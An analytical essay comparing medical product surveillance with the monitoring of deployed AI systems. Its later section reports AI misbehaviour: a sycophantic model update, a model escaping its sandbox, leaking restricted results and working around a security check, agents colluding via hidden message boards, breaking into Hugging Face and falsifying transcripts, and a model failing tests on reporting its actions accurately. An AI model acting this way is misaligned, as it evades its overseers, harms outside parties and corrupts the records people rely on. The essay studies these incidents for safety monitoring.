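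The obvious solution is for hospitals to pool their data. By the same formula, detecting the harm from tight glucose control at 90 days takes about 4,500 patients in each group. If a network of hospitals treating 4,500 such patients a year had randomly assigned half of them to the treatment, it would probably have detected the harm in a little over two years, instead of the eight that passed between the Leuven trial and NICE-SUGAR. But it would have had to follow each patient for 90 days. If it had counted deaths only up to day 28, when the difference between the groups was smaller, it would have needed about 23,600 patients in total and more than five years.

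## Surveillance of medical products and hospital harm

Regulators pool records from many hospitals and insurers to look for harm from medicines, vaccines and implants, because a single hospital treats too few patients to detect most of it. This monitoring begins when a product goes on sale. Before then, regulators rely mainly on trials that expose more people at each phase.

In phase 1, researchers give the product to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. With so few people, researchers can detect only harm that is fast and common. In 2006, six volunteers in London took TGN1412, an experimental antibody, and all six had organ failure within a day. In phase 2, researchers give the product to up to a few hundred patients to get a first idea of whether it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred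 to several thousand patients. If the trial is large enough, the control group lets them detect a small rise in a common problem.

Trials done before approval can miss rare or delayed harms. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), most trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if a harm occurs in none of 1,000 patients, its risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. A six-month trial of any size would miss a harm that takes seven months to appear.

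### What doctors do not report

After thalidomide damaged the limbs of thousands of babies around 1960, governments began asking doctors to report suspected reactions to medicines. In passive reporting of this kind, officials wait for doctors, patients or manufacturers to report suspected harm, then look for unusual clusters. The United States has run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System since 1990. In March 2026 the FDA brought its reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food together on one platform, as Fiscus explains in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. Laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents create much the same kind of system.

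Passive reporting covers a whole country cheaply, and anyone can report an unpredicted reaction. But Davis (2013) notes in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that many reactions go unreported and some reports contain unconfirmed diagnoses. Officials also do not know how many people received the product, or how many would have fallen ill without it.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting scheme. In the median study, 94 per cent of the reactions had not. If doctors report 6 per cent of cases, about 5 million people have to take a drug before there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one report of a reaction that affects 1 in 100,000.

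The 94 per cent includes many mild and familiar reactions, which a busy doctor may reasonably leave out, but in the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85 per cent still went unreported. Drugs usually cause toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is hard to overlook because the skin comes away in sheets. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme received reports of 4 per cent of 674 episodes over six years.

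Under-reporting is probably worse for slow harm. Hazell and Shakir could count only reactions that some researcher had recognised as such. If a drug contributes to an illness several years later, the doctor treating the illness may not know the patient took the drug and has little reason to ask.

### Harm inside hospitals

Hospitals also depend on their staff to report harm, and researchers have checked those reports against patients' records. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 795 patients who stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. Staff had reported four cases of harm among these patients, and a computer search of discharge codes found 35. Trained reviewers, mostly nurses and pharmacists, found 354 by reading the records for "triggers", such as an antidote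 or a sudden order to stop a drug, and investigating each one. A doctor checked their conclusions.

The staff's reports missed serious harm even though all three hospitals had invested heavily in safety. According to the breakdown in American Medical News (2011), reviewers found 14 cases in which patients needed life-saving treatment and four in which patients died, while the staff's reports included no cases of either kind. The reviewers will have missed some harm too, since they could find only what somebody had written down.

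In July 2025, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published a similar national check, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Investigators had already identified harm by reviewing the care of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, and they asked the hospitals whether they had recorded it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the details. Hospitals had missed 49 per cent of the 266 cases, and investigators could not tell whether another 16 per cent had been recorded. Hospitals were no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm. In 46 per cent of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

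Hospitals appear to miss a smaller share of patient harm than they used to. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that the inspector general's 2012 figure was 86 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from a wider definition, because the earlier study looked at incident reports, while the new one also counted harm that hospitals had found by reviewing records or monitoring patients electronically.

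Recording a harm also doesn't ensure that a hospital acts on it. Hospitals had recorded 94 of the 266 cases, and investigators had enough information on 48 of those to see what followed. Of these 48, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If the 48 are typical of recorded cases, roughly one in ten of all the harms led a hospital to change anything.

An AI company that relies on a complaint button has a voluntary reporting system like the hospitals'. It could copy Classen's method by having people read a random sample of conversations in full, subject to privacy rules, and count how many of the problems they find had led to a complaint.

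### Weekly monitoring of vaccines

Active surveillance does not wait for anyone to become suspicious. Researchers search the records of everyone who received a product, usually against a comparison group. One of the best-developed systems is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with four health plans in 1990. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* now lists 13 member organisations, 11 of which supply patient data. Since 2005 the Datalink has monitored new vaccines week by week:

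1. Before monitoring begins, researchers choose a handful of outcomes to look for. They take these from the vaccine's trials, early passive reports and published studies, and decide how soon after vaccination each should count.
2. Every week, each health plan counts how many members received the vaccine and how many of them then had each outcome, by age and sex. The patients' full records stay at the plan.
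3. Analysts combine the counts and compare them with a similar unvaccinated group, people who received a different vaccine, or the number that past rates would predict.
4. They apply a sequential test, which allows for the fact that they are looking every week.
5. If the result crosses the threshold, they check the coding, the comparison group and the timing of the cases, and read patients' charts. If the signal survives, they run a formal study and inform the committee that advises the country on vaccines.

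*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines in a population of 9.2 million. The monitoring produced ten signals, of which nine were spurious. These nine came from imprecise background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, or chance.

Before the system was running, Davis and his colleagues tested the method by replaying old data on two whooping cough vaccines. Earlier trials had shown that the newer vaccine caused fewer seizures, but in the replay it appeared to cause more. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures during the years when doctors were switching vaccines. After the team adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine looked safer again. An AI developer that improves its monitoring and its model in the same month can wrongly conclude that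 the model got worse, because better monitoring finds more faults.

The one real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which the FDA licensed in 2005. Toddlers who received it had twice as many seizures, mostly from fever, as those given the chickenpox vaccine separately. Nicola Klein and colleagues later estimated about one extra seizure for every 2,300 children. No paediatrician was likely to notice the increase, because fever often causes seizures at that age and doctors already knew that the older measles vaccine could cause them. The Datalink could detect this diffuse harm because the extra seizures clustered between seven and ten days after the injection. The advisory committee changed its recommendation in 2008.

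The system also helped to dismiss a concern about the meningitis vaccine Menactra. Soon after it came into use in 2005, doctors reported a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Weekly Datalink results showed no increase, and vaccination continued. Davis notes that a firmer answer needed a much larger study. Priscilla Velentgas and colleagues published one in 2012 and found no cases within six weeks of vaccination among about 1.4 million young people. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as about 2 in a million.

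Covid-19 vaccines showed that this method can miss a harm concentrated in one age group. Researchers had listed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, for monitoring from the start, though the trials had not reported it. But the first warnings came from doctors in Israel and the US military, who noticed it in young men. The National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025) reports that in June 2021, after Americans had received about 300 million doses of the mRNA vaccines, the Datalink still showed no signal across all ages, but showed a 3.5-fold increase among people aged 12 to 39. If that age group accounted for one in ten of the cases that would occur anyway, a 3.5-fold increase among them would raise the total by only a quarter. An AI developer that tracks only one average for all its users could similarly miss a serious effect on teenagers.

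Weekly monitoring was also never meant to detect harm that develops slowly. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 published studies that used the method and found that more than three-quarters covered two years of data or less.

### What Sentinel adds

The FDA's Sentinel System covers far more people and can study drugs as well as vaccines. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that about 138.7 million people are currently adding data. Insurers hold most of the data as claims for treatment. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's coordinators send the same program to each insurer, which runs it on its own records and returns only totals.

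Sentinel usually helps to check suspicions that were first raised elsewhere. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes one that proved correct. FDA staff read a published report of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. They used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often those children had low blood sugar. These findings, together with evidence from poison centres and other reports, led the FDA to add warnings to the whole class of drugs.

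Sentinel also helped the FDA dismiss a more prominent concern. In 2023 the agency began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, such as the weight-loss medicine Wegovy. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* compared patients with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with similar patients who had started other diabetes drugs. Patients on GLP-1 drugs had 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 patients a year, compared with 1.22 and 1.37 in the two comparison groups. In January 2026, after also reviewing trials and other studies, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss products.

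That took two and a half years, and the data are still compatible with anything from 19 per cent less self-harm to 8 per cent more, compared with the first alternative. An 8 per cent rise would mean about one extra case a year per 10,000 patients, or 1,000 among 10 million. The main comparison also left out people who take the drugs only to lose weight.

According to the Sentinel Initiative (2024), the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 170 safety concerns between 2016 and 2023, and 75 of these assessments contributed to a regulatory outcome. However, a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024) cites a review of 330 concerns that the FDA raised from 2016 to 2021. Officials had judged Sentinel's main system insufficient for 197 of them, often because insurance claims lack clinical detail. For example, a claim shows that a patient had a scan, but not what the scan found.

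Since 2022 the FDA has also used software to search Sentinel's data for unexpected problems without a particular suspicion in mind. The pilot searches left out cancer and pregnancy. One pilot search linked semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, to obesity and sleep apnoea, which are common among its users. By the end of 2024 the searches had produced two alerts that the FDA thought worth investigating, and it closed both after a preliminary look.

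Slow harm is hard to detect even with this much data. In April 2024 Sentinel's database held 1.3 billion person-years of records under 371 million patient identifiers, an average of three and a half years each. Americans often change insurers, and they usually get a new identifier when they do. Sentinel can link 11.8 million births to the mothers' records, which makes it useful for studying birth defects, but not for studying a disease that appears when the child is twenty. Three psoriasis drugs came onto the market between 2017 and 2019, and at the end of 2024 Sentinel was still studying whether they cause lymphoma.

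Registries can follow people for longer, often for decades. They enrol patients with a particular implant, disease or exposure and record what happens to them. Their value depends on their size and on having a fair comparison. In 2019 a registry of pregnant women who had taken the stimulants modafinil or armodafinil reported a higher rate of heart defects in their babies than in the general population of Atlanta. But the numbers were small and the mothers differed from other women in several ways. Two later analyses in Sentinel found no link. National registries of artificial hips, which record almost every operation in a country, have been much more useful.

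### Four harms and how people found them

| Product and harm | People exposed | Latency | Background rate | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield vaccine: blocked bowel in infants | More than 500,000 American infants | Mostly 3 to 14 days | About 1 infant in 2,000 a year | Doctors, through passive reports that CDC then checked against health records | 11 months from licence to suspension |
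| Rofecoxib (Vioxx): heart attacks and strokes | About 20 million Americans | Months or longer | About 8 in 1,000 a year in one trial's placebo group | Researchers running trials for other purposes | 5 years 4 months from approval to withdrawal |
| ASR metal-on-metal hip: early failure | About 93,000 patients worldwide | Several years | About 3 in 100 hips replaced within five years | Analysts at national registries | 7 years from launch to recall |
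| Diethylstilbestrol: vaginal cancer in daughters | 5 to 10 million Americans, counting mothers and children | Around two decades | Almost none at that age | A patient's mother and a hospital team, through a small comparison study | 24 years from approval for use in pregnancy |

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had an intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. One of about 4,600 infants on placebo also had one, and chance could easily explain the difference. Doctors began using the vaccine in late 1998, and by July 1999 they had reported 15 cases of intussusception.

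With about 1.5 million doses given, CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by coincidence in the week after a dose, and doctors had reported only 11. But CDC staff knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably much higher, and most of the reported cases had followed the first dose. They checked records from health plans, found signs of a higher rate among vaccinated infants, and told doctors to stop using the vaccine. According to Davis, formal studies later found that the risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination was more than 20 times normal. Passive reporting worked here because the harm was acute and unusual, and because the people reading the reports understood how incomplete they were.

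Rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many people who take arthritis drugs are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had no reason to report one. The first strong evidence came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial that Merck, the manufacturer, had run to show that rofecoxib caused less stomach harm than the older painkiller naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had about four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether Merck was right.

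Merck ran a placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe to find out whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. About 2,600 patients took either the drug or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on placebo, so a doctor with 100 such patients on the drug would have seen one extra event roughly every 17 months. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

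Active surveillance would have helped, but it would still have been slow. In 2007 Jeffrey Brown and colleagues ran a sequential test on past records from several large health plans, as if they had been monitoring rofecoxib since 2000. They found a signal in the 34th month, nearly two years before the withdrawal. A system of Sentinel's size would have found it sooner, but only if someone had thought to check for heart attacks.

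DePuy's ASR hip had a metal ball moving in a metal cup, and metal particles came off and damaged the tissue around the joint. A patient might walk well for years before the pain began. Each surgeon saw only a few failures and could blame the patient or the operation. The Australian registry recorded each patient's device and whether surgeons later replaced it, and by 2007 its analysts could see that the ASR was doing worse than other hips. DePuy withdrew it from Australia in late 2009 and worldwide in August 2010. Figures from the registry for England and Wales then showed that surgeons had replaced 12 to 13 per cent of ASR hips within five years, against about 3 per cent of hips generally.

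The difference was large, but a good registry could have found a smaller one. It would need about 5,300 hips of each kind to tell a failure rate of 4 per cent from one of 3 per cent, and it would still have to wait five years.

The ASR's route to American patients resembles the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues studied in software. The FDA cleared one version in 2005 without a clinical trial, because DePuy argued that it was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced the chain of equivalence back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Manufacturers had already stopped selling some of those devices because they failed too often.

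Doctors linked diethylstilbestrol to cancer without a surveillance system. The mother of one young patient asked whether taking the drug during pregnancy might have caused her daughter's cancer, and Arthur Herbst's team began asking other patients' mothers whether they had taken it. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had, compared with none of 32 mothers of similar women without the disease. A study this small would have found nothing if the cancer had been common.

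### How often new drugs show problems

These four cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them, or 32 per cent, had a new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or a public safety notice. There were 123 such events, of which only three were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years.

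That figure combines latency, detection and the regulator's response, so it is a rough measure of the whole loop. A company that releases an AI model every six weeks would release about 36 newer versions in that time. The figure counts only problems that the FDA acted on. A notice may concern a risk that later proves unreal, and a drug with no events may be causing harm that nobody has found.

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, while the manufacturer continues to study whether patients live longer. It is the closest thing in drug regulation to iterative deployment. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved this way had safety events 2.2 times as often as other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from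 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Earlier access may be worth this risk for a patient with a deadly cancer and no other treatment.

Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews, perhaps because the FDA decides fastest when the evidence is clearest. But drugs it approved just before a regulatory deadline had nearly twice as many events as other drugs.

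### What the delay cost

Defenders of learning from use can fairly point out that people eventually found these harms and that the products then stopped hurting new patients, but in some cases the products had already hurt many people.

Estimates of RotaShield's risk range from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, which implies 50 to 100 cases among the infants vaccinated. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the trials in order of date and concluded that the danger was clear by the end of 2000. If the harm was spread evenly over the time the drug was on sale, 62,000 to 98,000 of the cases came after that. The ASR hip led to something like 9,000 extra operations within five years of implantation, and patients who already had the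 implant still had it after the recall.

The cancer caused by diethylstilbestrol took a long time to appear, but doctors had a good reason to stop using the drug much earlier. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a placebo-controlled trial of about 1,600 pregnant women, which found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. Doctors went on prescribing it for 18 years. Better surveillance would not have shortened that delay, or the nearly four years between the first strong evidence against rofecoxib and its withdrawal, because people already had the evidence in both cases.

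Acting quickly can also do harm. When RotaShield left the market, rotavirus was killing around half a million children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. Even a risk of 1 in 5,000 would have been well worth taking there, but replacement vaccines did not arrive until 2006.

These failures led to more testing and monitoring. Regulators approved the vaccines that replaced RotaShield after trials of more than 60,000 infants each, large enough to detect a similar risk. RotaShield and rofecoxib together prompted CDC to build its weekly monitoring, and in 2016 the FDA began requiring clinical evidence before anyone could sell a metal-on-metal hip. These changes support the claim that use reveals problems that earlier tests miss, but two of the three were to test more before release.

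The reply also counts only the harms that people found. The daughters exposed to diethylstilbestrol give some idea of what the others might be. Because of the cancer, researchers kept following thousands of them, and in 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues reported on their health up to middle age. About 33 per cent had been infertile, compared with 15.5 per cent of similar women whose mothers had not taken the drug. Infertility had harmed far more of them than the cancer had. But infertility is common and has many causes, so without those first eight cancer patients, probably no one would have connected it with a pill their mothers took while pregnant.

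## Records of AI deployments

AI has nothing like Sentinel or the hip registries. Most of what outsiders know about how AI systems fail in use comes from accounts that companies published after something went wrong. These accounts are like medical case reports, which describe one patient in detail and can establish that something happens, but not how often. For each case, it helps to know what the developer's tests had shown, who noticed the problem, how long that took and what changed afterwards.

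### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and they finished about a day later, five days after the release began.

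The update's test results had looked good before release. A small number of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

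A larger A/B test would not have helped, because users approved of the flattery and a bigger sample would only have measured that approval more precisely. The testers' unease was the closest thing OpenAI had to a balancing measure, but it wasn't quantified, and the company had no rule for letting it stop a launch. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results are good.

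The fault was also easy to notice because it appeared all at once. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, users might never have complained. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

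Withdrawing the update ended users' exposure to it but didn't reveal how it had affected them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If 100 million of them used the new version and it pushed one in 100,000 into a disastrous decision, it harmed 1,000 people. OpenAI could have written the same account without knowing about any of them.

### Faults that looked like ordinary variation

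In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked at first like normal variation but turned out to be three separate faults in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software chose poor responses more often than it should have.

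The longest fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025). On 12 September, the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found all the causes.

Mohammed and colleagues had warned hospitals against dismissing such signals as ordinary variation. The mistake was easy to make because, as Anthropic reported, the misdirected requests were at first only 0.8 per cent of those sent to one model, though they reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August.

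Suppose users mark 2 per cent of normal answers as bad, and 20 per cent of answers spoiled by the fault. If 0.8 per cent of answers are spoiled, the overall rate rises from 2 to 2.14 per cent, and detecting the difference takes about 153,000 answers in each group. If 16 per cent are spoiled, the rate rises to 4.9 per cent, and about 600 answers in each group are enough. A large AI company can collect 153,000 answers quickly, so it could catch even the early fault, but only by comparing one set of servers with another. If it compared this month's average across all servers with last month's, the difference could also come from a change in what users asked.

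Anthropic published its findings on the 2025 faults in unusual detail and promised better monitoring. Seven months later it had to explain another decline in quality, in its programming tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three unrelated product changes, which affected different users at different times. Users again described very different symptoms, which made the causes hard to separate. The 2026 changes were in a different part of the system, so Anthropic had not simply repeated an error, but what it learned in 2025 did not prevent weeks of new complaints.

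### The long-running model

OpenAI's staff noticed the failures of the long-running model that the company paused and then restored in 2026. In one session, the model got out of its restricted environment and published research results that its user had told it to share only inside the company. In another, it worked around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI explains that its controls checked each action separately, so they could allow every step of a sequence that was unacceptable as a whole.

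The new monitor reviews the whole session and can pause it. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One of the misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. A hospital would call that a near miss, and grading it by its outcome understates the danger.

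OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It did not give the number of sessions, which is needed to calculate how high the true rate could still be.

Limiting access kept most of the consequences inside the company, but not all of them. The model published results describing a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other researchers had already seen them, and at least six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited them. This leak was probably useful, but a dangerous discovery would have been just as hard to take back.

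### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published its account of that model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators connected a different group of OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During tests of hacking ability, agents that were supposed to be isolated had found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broken into outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

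- *12 May.* During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- *Late May.* An internal team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- *4 to 8 July.* The agents' activity crashes a shared service. Security staff rebuild it, which happens to erase the messages, and the tests resume. Agents soon set up a new board.
- *10 to 13 July.* Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems.
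- *16 July.* Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it.
- *19 July.* A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents, and they begin stopping the tests.

The alert came 68 days after the first message and about 54 days after staff first saw signs of trouble. The team that handled the July crash did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they repaired the service without finding out what the agents had been doing with it. The American hospitals that recorded harm and then changed nothing had the same weakness.

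OpenAI already had software that monitors the written reasoning of its models, but was not running it on these tests. The company says that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on this case. The company also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. Someone charting those rates at the time might have seen the problem weeks earlier.

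In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Two of the outside investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. They reported that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

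Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had made small-scale falsifications to about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas hospital patients do not usually alter their own notes.

METR wants investigators to be able to trace such an incident to its cause by running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reports. It would also like them to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, which would be an experiment with the original model as the control.

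### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (Geo News, 2026) reports that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report accurately what it had done. OpenAI was releasing models very quickly at the time. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the cancellation, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

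In this case, testing caught the fault and the public never used the model. OpenAI had been turning the summer's failures into new tests. If those tests caught the fault, OpenAI used lessons from earlier systems to keep a later one from doing harm, as defenders of iterative deployment say should happen.

Correcting the model is harder than stopping it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, added that tests of single agents cannot always predict how groups of agents will behave.

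### The Epic sepsis model

An AI model for sepsis that hundreds of hospitals adopted performed worse than its developer's figures suggested. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills many patients whose treatment starts too late. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, developed the model on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems and sold it to hospitals. The model calculated each patient's risk every fifteen minutes and could alert staff when that risk rose.

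In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and a perfect model would achieve 100. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the Michigan researchers found 63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

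Staff would have had trouble noticing this themselves. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, which was often enough for the alerts to seem useful. When the model failed to flag a patient with sepsis, a doctor usually made the diagnosis anyway, and nobody recorded the miss. Wong's team could measure the failures because the hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis, whether or not the model had flagged them.

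Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, explained in 2024 why such a model can look better than it is. Its inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the figure fell to 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. By then Epic had released a revised model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients.

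Hospitals now check predictive models more often, though unevenly. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65 per cent of American hospitals had been using such models in 2023. Of these, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had tested it for bias. In a federal survey covering 2024, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI said that they evaluated it after introducing it. A hospital can answer yes after a single check, so the figure is weak evidence that hospitals would notice a gradual decline in performance. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, recommended continuing checks and confidential reporting of safety problems involving AI, but did not require either for accreditation.

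### What the detected cases have in common

| Case | Earlier tests | Who noticed | Time | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Good scores and user approval; a few testers uneasy | Users and OpenAI staff | 5 days from release to full withdrawal | Any decisions users had made on its advice |
| Claude faults, 2025 | Missed the decline | Users | 30 days for the longest fault | Any errors in work users had already done |
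| Long-running model | Did not cover the behaviour | OpenAI staff | Not published | Results that others had copied |
| Hugging Face break-in | Took place during a test | OpenAI staff, then a security alert | 68 days from first message to alert | Private data that agents had copied |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed | OpenAI's testers | Before release | Nothing in public use |
| Epic sepsis model | Good figures from the developer | Outside researchers | Years | Any harm from late treatment |

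The five cases from AI companies met the conditions in which trial and error works best. The fault appeared within seconds or days of its cause and was strange enough for a person to recognise from the conversation or the log. The developer could stop the system because it controlled the servers.

The Epic model met fewer of them. Each patient it missed looked like an ordinary case of late diagnosis, so researchers could see the failure only by counting thousands of patients whose outcomes they knew. Of the six cases, this one is the most like rofecoxib and took the longest to discover. Hospitals had the outcome data all along, but AI companies usually don't have such data.

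### Harms that leave no record

These cases can overstate how often AI fails in fast and obvious ways, because such failures are easier to detect. Suppose a system has 50 obvious faults and 50 slow or diffuse ones. If the developer finds 90 per cent of the obvious faults and 2 per cent of the others, it will record 45 obvious faults and one slow or diffuse one. Obvious faults would then make up 98 per cent of the record but only half of the system's faults. The average time to detection would also look too short, because the faults that take longest to find are not yet included.

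The record is also short. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody can yet have observed harms from its use that take five years to appear. Doctors who judged diethylstilbestrol after four years would have found no cancers in the daughters of women who took it.

Companies also choose what to publish. One that finds a fault may keep quiet about it, as some hospital teams did with their failed projects. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing accounts, but except for the case of the long-running model, users or an outside company already knew about the problems they described. Comparing companies by their number of published incidents would therefore favor those that look for faults least or publish least about them.

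A developer could estimate how many faults it is missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose users' complaints reveal 40 faults and a separate audit of randomly chosen conversations reveals 30, with 10 faults appearing in both. The audit found a quarter of the faults users reported. If it also found a quarter of all faults, there are 120 in total, and 60 are still unknown. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious faults, and neither method can find a harm that begins after the conversation ends.

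### How developers have changed the loop

After the summer of 2026, AI companies placed more restrictions on public access to new models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models first to selected partners and slowing some releases. Starting with a small group limits the damage from a fault that appears quickly, but it also reduces what the developer can learn. Rare harms will seldom appear in a small group, and partners chosen for their expertise are unlikely to include many vulnerable users, such as lonely teenagers.

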